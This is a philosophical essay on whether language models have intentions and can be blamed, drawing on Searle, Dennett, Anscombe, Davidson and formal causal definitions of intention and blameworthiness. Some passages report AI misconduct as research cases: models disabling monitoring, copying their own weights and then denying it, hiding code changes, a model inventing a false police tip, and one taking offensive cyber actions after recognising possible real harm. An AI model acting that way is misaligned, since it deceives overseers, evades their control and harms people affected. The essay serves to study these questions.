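In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People pass in strings of characters, he looks up their shapes in the rulebook, and he passes out the strings it tells him to. He doesn't know that the incoming strings are questions, but the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. Searle says he would still understand no Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing relevant that he lacks, so running the program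 isn't sufficient for understanding.

Unlike Ziff, Searle didn't think that the concept of a machine excludes having a mind. He said that we are machines ourselves and that we can think. He claimed that brains produce understanding through their causal powers, and that shuffling symbols by rule doesn't reproduce those powers, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word. But if someone asked him in Chinese what he likes to eat, the rules might produce "dumplings" even though he hates dumplings. So there could be a second set of beliefs and preferences in him besides his own, and his ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether there is.

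Others replied that the program would understand if engineers put it in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle said that the cameras would only bring more symbols into the room. This is the weaker of his two answers, because whether a state is about dumplings may depend on how it is connected to them, and the man in the room might be unable to notice the connection.

Searle also distinguished *intrinsic* from *derived* intentionality. The word "butter" on a shopping list is about butter only because people use those marks that way, while the shopper's thought is about butter whether or not anyone interprets it. On Searle's view, everything a computer produces has only derived intentionality.

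Daniel Dennett denied that the difference is so deep. He imagined a vending machine built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Whether it is now making mistakes depends on what people are using it for, not on anything inside it. Dennett thought that our own states are in a similar position, because what they are about depends on what natural selection shaped them to do. Searle's supporters object that natural selection doesn't interpret anything. If every state got its meaning from an interpreter, the interpreter's own states would need an interpreter too, and so on without end. Dennett answered that the regress ends in processes that understand nothing, from which understanding gradually developed.

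Dennett's own view is based on the *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. For example, it is far easier to predict a chess program by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules than by studying its electronics or code. He held that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is tells us nothing new about what it will do.

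Ned Block's counterexample to views like this is a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation up to an hour long. It would talk as well as a person, so we could predict it from the intentional stance, but it only looks replies up, and Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. Dennett could reply that no such machine would fit in the universe. The counterexample still works against the stance as an analysis, because an analysis has to hold in merely possible cases too. But the stance can still serve as evidence, because a real system that converses well can't be looking up whole conversations, so something more interesting must be going on inside it.

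In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. From its internal activity, they could tell which squares were occupied and by which player. When they altered the internal record of one square, the model proposed moves that were legal on the altered board. The model therefore uses these internal states to track the board, whether or not anyone interprets them. A follower of Searle can still say that tracking the board isn't the same as meaning something, but must then explain what else the model would need.

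### Cappelen and Dever's argument

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), where they argue that models like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in full. They start from plain observations, such as that ChatGPT answered a question or suggested a restaurant, rather than from a theory of mind or facts about predicting words. They then reason that answering a question implies knowing something, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending. When a critic says that models lack something essential, such as a body, Cappelen and Dever look for people who lack it too, or argue that models do have it. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

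Their opponents can object that the observations are not neutral. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that a verb such as "say" already encourages readers to see its subject as an intentional speaker. If "answered" means what it means for a person, describing the machine this way assumes the conclusion. If it means only that the machine produced suitable output, then a pocket calculator answers questions too, and answering is not evidence of knowing.

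Cappelen and Dever can reply that nobody goes on thinking that a calculator is a speaker. They make a similar point about ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, where the impression of talking to someone soon wears off. With current models, the impression lasts. *Anthropomorphism* answers that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more lasting impression may simply be a stronger illusion. The point about accuracy proves little, since people also become less accurate when they are tired. The point about illusion is fair, and to answer it we have to look at something other than the impression.

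Even if the whole argument succeeds, we would still have to find out what the agent intended. "Acting implies intending" establishes only that it intended something. The man with the bath also intended something, but he didn't intend to use up the hot water.

### Can a model tell us what it intends?

The obvious way to find out what someone intends is to ask. Several recent experiments test whether a model's answers would be worth having.

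In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey found the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity while the model was processing something unrelated, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, named the right concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. Fenoglio calls the ability limited, "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

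Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to intention. He asked a model what word a sentence about a crooked painting brought to mind, and then wrote the word "bread" into its answer himself. When he asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model answered that the word was an accident. He then repeated the test, this time also inserting the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity at a point before the word appeared. This made the model more likely to say it had meant the word, and it invented an explanation. Anscombe's detective would have relied on the transcript alone, but the transcript was the same both times, so the model's answer must also have drawn on something about its earlier state.

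People also invent explanations, so the model's invented explanation doesn't by itself set it apart from them. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the swap, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

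Models also misdescribe how they work. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates the sum while another computes that the last digit is 5. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. Anscombe requires someone adding two numbers to know that he is adding them, not how his brain does it, so this kind of error shouldn't worry her followers.

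Davidson's analysis depends more on whether the reasons a model writes down are the ones that cause its behaviour. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions and slipped in hints about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. In the other cases, the written reasoning left out a reason that had affected the answer.

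A more recent case comes from Anthropic's September 2026 analysis of incidents in which Claude models took harmful actions while working on cybersecurity exercises. In one transcript, Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned that it was in a simulation. That belief would be a good excuse, because a person who believes she is playing a game doesn't intend real damage. The researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the belief that it was in a simulation can't be the whole explanation. This was only one transcript, but Davidson's analysis calls for this kind of test, changing the supposed belief to see whether the behaviour changes.

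These results show that a model's account of what it was trying to do is weak evidence, which someone has to check against its behaviour and internal states. They don't show that models have no intentions, since a person who is badly wrong about his own motives still has motives.

### What was the false tip for?

Anthropic wrote that Claude, in the Philadelphia case, appears to have "only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone. Bot Mutiny reports that the company said its view may change with further analysis. Anthropic's explanation is also a claim about intention, because producing content for a task means aiming at something.

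Anscombe would have us ask a series of "why" questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it recalled seeing someone in order to fill in the box, and it filled in the box in order to complete an example task. If this is right, none of the answers is "to mislead the police". Anscombe discussed a man who pumps water into a house and knows that someone has poisoned the water, but who cares only about his pay and is just doing his usual job. She held that he doesn't poison the household *intentionally*, though he certainly isn't innocent. Claude Haiku 4.5 may be like this man, or it may not even have registered that the statement was false. Asking the model now would not help much, because a new run would have only the transcript to go on.

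Davidson's analysis suggests two rival explanations. Either the model wanted to finish the task and believed that completing the form would finish it, or it wanted the police to believe something false and believed that this message would convince them. An experimenter could tell these apart by rerunning the task on altered copies of the page. If the form had a field for a favourite recipe and the model invented one just as readily, the first explanation would look better. If the experimenter added a note that detectives ignore tips without a physical description, and the model then made one up, we would have some reason to suspect that it cared about being believed.

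On Bratman's account, someone who plans to mislead the police has to work out how to make the tip convincing. The model doesn't seem to have worked on this. It referred to "the description" of a suspect when the page gave none, and it asked the police to get in touch without saying how. The missing contact details are poor evidence against such a plan, because the model's instructions ruled out entering personal data. The missing description is better evidence, although someone can intend to deceive and do it badly.

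On all three analyses, the system more plausibly intended to fill in a form than to deceive anyone, provided that its states are about the form at all. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model presented itself as someone who might know about the case. That accurately describes what the message conveyed, whether or not the model had any aim that concerned the police.

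### Deception and scheming

Biologists speak of deception without supposing that anyone intends it. Females of some firefly species copy the flashes of another species and eat the males that come looking for a mate. The flashing evolved because it fools the males, which is enough for deception in this sense. A language model could deceive in the same way if training had rewarded it for outputs that misled the people scoring them. The Philadelphia tip is a poor example even of this kind of deception, since it fooled nobody and there is no sign that training had rewarded the model for fooling the police.

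AI safety researchers use the stronger term "scheming" for a system that covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research reported examples in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). They gave models a goal and files showing that the developers wanted something else or planned to replace the model. Some models switched off a monitoring system or tried to copy what they took to be their own parameters to another server, and some then denied it. In many of the tests, the researchers had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs, so a sceptic can say that it was following instructions.

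*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes to sign. In the 1970s, researchers reported that chimpanzees were using signs creatively and combining them into something like sentences. Then Herbert Terrace studied video recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs repeated what the teacher had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues think that work on scheming risks the same mistakes: attributing human traits too freely, relying on striking anecdotes, and lacking a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They want proper control conditions and more careful language, but they don't say that AI systems could never scheme.

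Anthropic's alignment researchers use bold language when they describe agentic misalignment as a case in which a model "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions", for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. As evidence, they can point to altered records and hidden code changes, which anyone can inspect. But "its own motivation" is a hypothesis about why the model made those changes, and Shea, for one, would reject it.

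The philosopher Raphaël Millière argued in 2026 that intentional descriptions of AI systems can be justified by how well they predict behaviour. This gives Summerfield and colleagues much of what they ask for without banning the vocabulary. Suppose a model has hidden a change it made to a program. If it was scheming, it should hide such changes more often when it has reason to think someone would reverse them, find another way to hide them when the first is blocked, and stop hiding changes that are harmless to its goal. If it was only continuing a familiar story about a rogue AI, its behaviour should depend on how much the situation resembles the story. Researchers can test both predictions without first deciding whether the model is conscious.

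Followers of Searle will say that successful predictions show only that the model behaves *as if* it intended things, and they may be right about what intending is. But a company that wants to know whether its model will hide the next change has the same reason to describe it as intending things whether or not they are right, as long as the predictions hold.

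## Can intention and blame be defined exactly enough to test for in a machine?

If successful predictions can justify saying that a model intended something, we need to know which predictions follow from that claim. Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman wrote about people and left this fairly open. Several computer scientists have since tried to define intention and blame with formulas that a researcher could apply to a machine. Most of their definitions of intention build on the idea that you intend an outcome if you would lose your reason to act were it going to happen anyway. For example, you intend to make your tomatoes grow by watering them if you wouldn't bother when they were going to grow just as well without you. Watering them also gets your shoes wet, but you don't intend that, because you would still water them if your shoes were going to get wet anyway.

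### Fixing an outcome

To use this idea, we have to work out what someone would do if an outcome no longer depended on her. Researchers do this with a *structural causal model*, which consists of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route over cobbles or a slow one through a park. A simple model has three variables: the route, whether the parcel arrives on time, and whether the robot makes a noise. Under its equations, the parcel arrives on time and the robot makes a noise if it takes the fast route, and neither happens if it takes the slow one. Background variables represent the weather and anything else the equations don't explain, and the robot assigns a probability to each way these might turn out.

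We could not learn from records of past deliveries whether the robot was aiming for punctuality or noise, because the two always occurred together. In the model we can separate them by replacing the equation for delivery with the fixed value "on time" and leaving the other equations unchanged. The parcel then arrives on time even if the robot takes the quiet route, as if a neighbour had carried it there.

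*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses such models to define both concepts. It assumes that an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the total value of its possible results to the agent, with each result weighted by its probability. For our robot, arriving on time is worth 10, arriving late is worth 6, and noise is worth −1.

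| What we fix | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 1 = 9 | 6 |
| Delivery on time | 9 | 10 |
| Noise | 9 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Both | 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The robot takes the fast route because it scores 9 and the slow route scores 6. If the parcel were going to arrive on time anyway, the slow route would score 10 and the robot would have no reason to hurry, so it intended to deliver on time. If the noise were going to happen anyway, the fast route would still score higher, by 9 to 5, so the robot did not intend the noise.

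In general, an agent who does *a* intends to affect an outcome O if O belongs to some set of outcomes O′ for which

Σₖ Pr(k) · U(k, a) ≤ max Σₖ Pr(k) · U(k, a′, O′ₐ)

and no smaller set meets this condition. Here k runs through the situations that the agent considers possible. The left side is the expected utility of what the agent did. The right side is the expected utility of the best alternative, a′, when we fix the outcomes in O′ as *a* would have made them. The alternatives come from a *reference set*, REF(a), which whoever builds the model has to choose.

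The requirement that no smaller set will do excludes side effects. Fixing both the noise and the delivery makes the two routes tie at 9, which meets the condition. But fixing the delivery alone was already enough, so the noise doesn't count as intended.

The formula needs sets because people can have several reasons for one act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He would lose his reason only if both deaths were going to happen anyway, so we have to test them together.

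A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death if the patient dies. So Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the intended result is the one that has the highest utility for the agent among those the agent thinks the action might bring about.

### Running the test on a machine

These calculations require the agent's utilities, and nobody can look up GPT-4's. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) suggests that we can plausibly say a system wants an outcome if training directly rewards it for that outcome. But a system can come to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for, as the video-game program did when it ran past its coin.

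Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, repair Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention and then turn it into an experiment. They change the rule that the intended result is the best possible one. They describe an algorithm that recommends videos and earns utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm, though it cannot bring this about. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues instead hold an outcome fixed only in situations where getting it was part of the agent's reason for its choice. They prove that, under their definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

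For the experiment, they replace the comparison of utilities with a comparison of behaviour:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with the outcome fixed)

Γ(M) is what the system does in environment M. If the system does something else once the outcome is guaranteed, it intended the outcome, again provided that guaranteeing a smaller set of outcomes would not have had the same effect. This test provably agrees with the definition in terms of utilities for a system that always does what is best for its goals, however its environment changes, and that changes course only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, at best.

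Ward and colleagues apply the test to published experiments with CoinRun, the game in which the program ran past the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of that program, it still went on to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not its reason for going there. Another program, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it, so it intended to get the coin.

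The researchers also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana" once, and when the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that this was a great choice and gave no hints. When the question mentioned an apple instead, it still hinted at a banana. In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It worked towards "monkey" first and then "banana", so it intended the means as well as the end.

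In a more serious case, a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he said an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to take the aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek medical help.

Ward and colleagues' last case raises a difficulty for their test. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make a bomb. They offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have led it to put more weight on avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than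 tell GPT-4 that the outcome was already settled. The sentence about the ambulance might have done so too. A control would help, such as a user who mentions that an ambulance has just driven past. The apple is a control of this kind in the banana test.

Altered copies of the Philadelphia police page could fix outcomes in the same way. If the page showed that someone had already completed the form as an example, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved on, the model had probably intended to complete the form. If the page showed that detectives already believed a witness had seen someone on that street, and the model still wrote the same sentence, it probably wasn't writing it to make them believe that.

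A model might also carry on as before because it failed to notice a change. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may show that a model lacks an ability, not a goal. The researchers therefore test a model's abilities first, then alter its surroundings, and also look for information about the goal in its internal activity. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with an "intention quotient", which is close to 1 when there is strong evidence that a system acted intentionally. This seems sensible, since a single changed reply from a language model may be due to chance.

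### A number for blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame as a matter of degree. Let φ be a bad outcome, *a* what the agent did and a′ something else the agent could have done. They first work out how much likelier *a* made the outcome:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

They then reduce this number if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

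Here c is the cost of an action to the agent, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less the costs matter. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest figure that any alternative yields.

In one of their examples, six people will die if a man does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will have only a 20 per cent chance of dying. He does nothing. His degree of blameworthiness for the five deaths is 0, because he could not have made them less likely. For the sixth, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If pulling the lever would have cost him 2 and N is 10, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.8 × 8/10 = 0.64. If the only way to save someone had been to give up his own life, the figure could be close to 0.

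The probabilities can differ from the agent's own. A doctor who never read the warnings about a drug may sincerely think it is safe, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities he should have had. Medical training gives us some idea of what a doctor should know, but it is much less clear what an AI agent should know about a police form.

The formula gives an odd result for a firing squad. If each of ten soldiers is certain that the other nine will shoot, none of them makes the prisoner's death any likelier, so none has any blame. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible. On his definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

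- *Control*: the agent had control over the action.
- *Causation*: the action caused the outcome.
- *Knowledge*: the agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

Each soldier meets the last condition because he could have held his fire. If o is the outcome, the condition is that either Pr(o if a) > Pr(o if a′), or these are equal and Pr(a causes o) > Pr(a′ causes o).

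Beckers puts the likelihood of the outcome first because of cases like this one. An assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that his partner will set off a bomb. He can flip a switch that makes the explosion certain, but because of the wiring, his choice has a 40 per cent chance of being a cause of the explosion if he flips the switch and a 60 per cent chance if he leaves it alone. If all that mattered was avoiding being a cause, he should flip the switch, even though that makes the explosion certain.

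Beckers's condition on causation allows an action to cause an outcome that would have happened without it. Two snipers whose bullets hit a man's heart at the same moment, for example, both cause his death, though he would have died if only one had fired. Roughly, Beckers requires that the action was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the outcome, and that some alternative action would not have led to the outcome by the same route. A third sniper, whose bullet passes over the man as he falls, is not a cause of his death.

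Beckers wants a definition that today's AI systems can meet, and he makes the control condition very easy to satisfy by assuming that a system controls whatever results from the correct operation of its program. Suppose a navigation program estimates a 30 per cent chance of delay on one road and 10 per cent on another, and sends an ambulance down the first because it is shorter. The ambulance gets stuck. The program worked correctly, caused the delay and, if an estimate counts as a belief, believed that a delay was less likely on the other road. On Beckers's definition the program is morally responsible for the delay, but most of us would blame the person who programmed it to prefer short roads.

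Beckers can reply that he is defining something weaker than blame, and that a later account of blame would have to add harm and possibly intention. But then it is unclear what makes this kind of responsibility *moral*, since a chess program that gives up its queen could meet the same conditions for being responsible for the loss.

### Who chooses the variables?

We can't use any of these formulas until somebody has chosen the variables and alternatives. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency depends on such choices. They start from conditions for agency much like those of Barandiaran and his colleagues, and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a prior commitment, such as a decision about where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. They call these commitments together a *reference frame*.

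The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. Whether we identify an agent as the source of an action may similarly depend on which variables we use to describe the system. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to roll downhill, so we need some rule for deciding which goals to take seriously. We could also describe a program that follows a fixed rule as adapting, because its output changes with its input, or as not adapting, because the rule never changes.

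Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work. They leave open how to choose a frame but call the choice "arbitrary", which goes too far. Whether a passenger on a train is moving depends on whether we measure against the carriage or the track, but once we choose one, there is a right answer. Some frames are also more useful than others, and Dennett's intentional stance suggests choosing the one that predicts best.

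The choice of frame sometimes matches how we ordinarily talk. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents. If the alternative is having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the other job, he intended only to impress her. We would expect him to give the first answer to "why did you take a job?" and the second to "why did you take *that* job?"

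Other cases are more troubling. A student studies for an exam because she wants good grades and the job they will bring. If we hold the good grades fixed, she gets the job anyway and has no reason to study, so under the formula she did not intend to get the job. If we add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, then under the formula she did intend to get the job, though nothing about her has changed.

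Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find something similar in a version of the trolley problem, in which a man diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one person and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, he intended the hit but not the death, whereas if one variable covers both, he intended the death as well. They suggest using one variable if he cannot imagine the person surviving the hit. The right choice of variables therefore depends on how the agent divides up the world. As the case of the explosive showed, we would have to find that out for a language model.

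Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can ever settle exactly what a system's goal is. When a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. We can swap in another kind of cheese and watch what the mouse does, but a finer question about its goal always remains. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. But we can also always ask finer questions about what people want, and we can often rule out enough answers for the purpose at hand.

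### Capturing the concept or replacing it

Under the formula, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, because he would have no reason to buy the ticket if he were going to win anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that in ordinary English he only *hopes* to win. Requiring a reasonable chance of success would not fix this, because a sniper who takes a shot with one chance in a million still intends to kill his target.

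The formula also does not resolve an old difficulty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an action counts as intended only if the agent had an alternative, and that Davidson's nervous climber had none when he lost his grip. They are right that he did not intend to let go, but the formula gives this result only if whoever builds the model has already decided that he did not choose to let go.

The word "intend" can have two senses. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, discusses a case from English law in which a man blows up his own plane for the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die. Under the formula he did not intend their deaths, since he would have planted the bomb even if they were going to survive. An English jury can still find that he had the intention needed for murder, if death was virtually certain and he knew it. Ashton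 adds a second formula for this *oblique intent*, which covers a side effect whose probability is above some threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves its aim. The condition that the action achieves its aim brings in a bomber whose device has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, because the passengers will certainly die if it does.

Cases like the lottery ticket would refute these formulas as analyses of the everyday concept, but the formulas may be attempts to improve on it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this *explication*, which turns "an inexact, prescientific concept" into an exact one (quoted in De Benedetto 2023). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar to the old one, fruitful in research and, other things being equal, simple. It need not cover all the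 same things. For example, people once counted whales as fish, and biologists made the concept of a fish more useful by leaving whales out.

By these standards, the definitions of intention do fairly well. They separate aims from side effects much as we do, and they suggest experiments that nobody would have thought of from the word "intend" alone. But they are less exact than they look, because the precise formula depends on an imprecise choice of variables and alternatives. Some researchers openly treat such words as replacements. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses "belief", "preference" and "commitment" as "operational descriptions" of what its researchers measured. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls Ward and colleagues' definition "behavioral rather than mentalistic". It then looks for intent in how people have designed an algorithm,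 which is even further from asking what the algorithm itself intends.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary words and disappear once we speak more precisely. He may be right about whether a lottery player intends to win, since little depends on the answer. His reply is less convincing for blame. An autonomous car could use Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blame score to compare its options before it acts, which is roughly the use they have in mind. But a person injured by the car may want to know whether it makes sense to resent it, and they can't learn that from a score of 0.64.

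## What would a machine need in order to be morally responsible?

Someone who resents a car for injuring her treats it as something that owed her more care, which goes beyond wishing it had better brakes. Philosophers disagree about what makes something a fitting target of resentment, but most begin with two conditions that go back to Aristotle. The *control condition* is that what happened was up to the person. Sailors blown off course by a storm don't meet it. The *knowledge condition* is that the person knew what she was doing, or should have known. A host who gives a guest a drink, unaware that someone has poisoned it, doesn't meet this condition.

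### Control and knowledge

Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues (2022), in *Blame It on the AI?*, split the control condition and the knowledge condition into two parts each. To be in control, an agent must bring about the outcome through something it starts and controls itself, and must act without coercion. To have the right knowledge, it must know the relevant facts and be able to judge the moral significance of what it does. They allow that someone who meets the conditions less fully is less responsible.

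Constantinescu and colleagues try this test on an imaginary app that gives moral advice. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma. If the doctors do nothing, Zack will die and his organs will save three people. If they intervene, he may live another ten years in poor health. Adam asks the app what to do and follows its advice. Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that the app fails all four parts of the test. Adam, not the app, started the action. The app can't go beyond the data and preferences people gave it, it knows only what Adam tells it, and it has no life experience from which to learn practical wisdom.

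An AI agent starts and controls its actions more fully than this app does, because it fills in a form and sends it without a person stepping in. A person gave Claude Haiku 4.5 its task, but employers give their staff tasks too. The argument about coercion is weak even for the app. Constantinescu and colleagues distinguish a voter who follows a newspaper's recommendation from one who obeys a death threat, and they compare the app to the threatened voter. But the threatened voter wants to vote differently. A model's training is comparable to the threat only if it overrode some contrary preference the model had.

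The police page contained enough information for Claude Haiku 4.5 to work out that "the description" was invented. The model may not have realized this, but ignorance isn't always an excuse. Aristotle blamed drunk people for what they did in ignorance, because they could have stayed sober. The ability to judge moral significance is harder to test for than knowledge of the facts, and much of the disagreement about machines is over what that ability involves.

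### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They accept Harry Frankfurt's argument that a person can be to blame even if he couldn't have done anything else. Suppose Black wants Jones to rob a bank, and has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will force him to do it if he hesitates. Jones robs the bank for his own reasons, and the device never switches on. He could not have avoided the robbery, but most people would still blame him. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility depends on the process that actually led to the action, which must respond to reasons and be the person's own.

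A process responds to reasons if it is both *receptive* and *reactive*. It is receptive if, in a range of imagined circumstances, the person would recognise good reasons to act differently. These reasons must include some moral ones and form a pattern that makes sense. The process is reactive if, in at least one of those circumstances, the person would act on such a reason. One circumstance is enough, because an embezzler who would stop if his boss walked in is able to stop.

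We could test a model for both with altered copies of the police page. An experimenter could add a note saying that false tips had delayed the detectives by a week. If the model then left the form empty but still filled in a restaurant's booking form, its behaviour would seem to depend on a moral reason. But if it stopped when the page mentioned the victim's mother and not when it mentioned the victim's father, it would probably be reacting to particular words.

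In the cybersecurity transcript that Anthropic's researchers edited, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and carried on anyway. Fischer and Ravizza could say that it was receptive to reasons but did not react to them. This doesn't excuse it, since people also do what they know to be wrong. Another language model, GPT-4, did stop when it refused to translate the instructions for an explosive once the user had named the explosive, though it may have been reacting to the word itself.

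In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) distinguishes three abilities that such tests can conflate. An agent has to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against what it might do, and decide differently if they change. For example, someone may know that causing pain counts against an action but be bad at recognizing pain in people's faces. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have failed to notice that its example would go to a real murder inquiry, or it may have noticed and given this no weight. Only the second would look like a fault in its values.

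Fischer and Ravizza think that people make a way of deciding their own by *taking responsibility* for it. As children grow up, they learn from evidence that their choices affect the world and that other people may fairly blame them. A language model can say the same things about itself because people have written many similar statements or because a company trained it to, but that would not be enough. An AI agent that drew these conclusions from a record of what it did and how people reacted would come closer. Nothing in the theory rules this out for a machine, but a model that starts each task with no memory of the last one has little chance to do it.

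### Resentment and the objective attitude

Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts from blame. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you would resent only the contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are responses to the good or ill will that other people show us, and Strawson called them *reactive attitudes*.

We give up resentment for two kinds of reason. An excuse, such as "she didn't know" or "someone pushed him", shows that the act didn't express ill will, but the person can still be blamed on other occasions. An exemption applies to the person rather than to a particular act. We don't resent a toddler, or someone with a severe psychosis, as we would another adult. We take what Strawson called the *objective attitude* and think about how to manage, treat or train them.

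Anthropic's explanation that Claude was only producing example content sounds like an excuse, but in practice people treated the model as exempt. The police criticised the company, which began changing its training, and nobody seems to have demanded an apology from Claude Haiku 4.5. This doesn't show that the exemption was correct, because we can take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults too, as Strawson noticed, for instance to escape the strain of dealing with them.

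Strawson's readers disagree about what would make an exemption correct. Some take him to mean that a responsible person is just someone whom people hold responsible. On that reading, machines would become responsible if enough people came to resent them. But we also have standards for correcting our resentment. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, notes that people get angry with a smartphone and, on reflection, find their anger unreasonable. Resentment of AI agents could be the same kind of mistake, however common it became.

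Gary Watson read Strawson differently. On his reading, to blame someone is to make a moral demand of them, so blame is out of place if they can't understand it. A chatbot often answers a reproach with an apology and a better reply, so the demand has some effect. But the effect normally lasts only as long as the conversation, and it doesn't reach the thousands of other runs of the model. To change those, the company has to retrain the model, as someone with the objective attitude would.

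### Attributable, answerable, accountable

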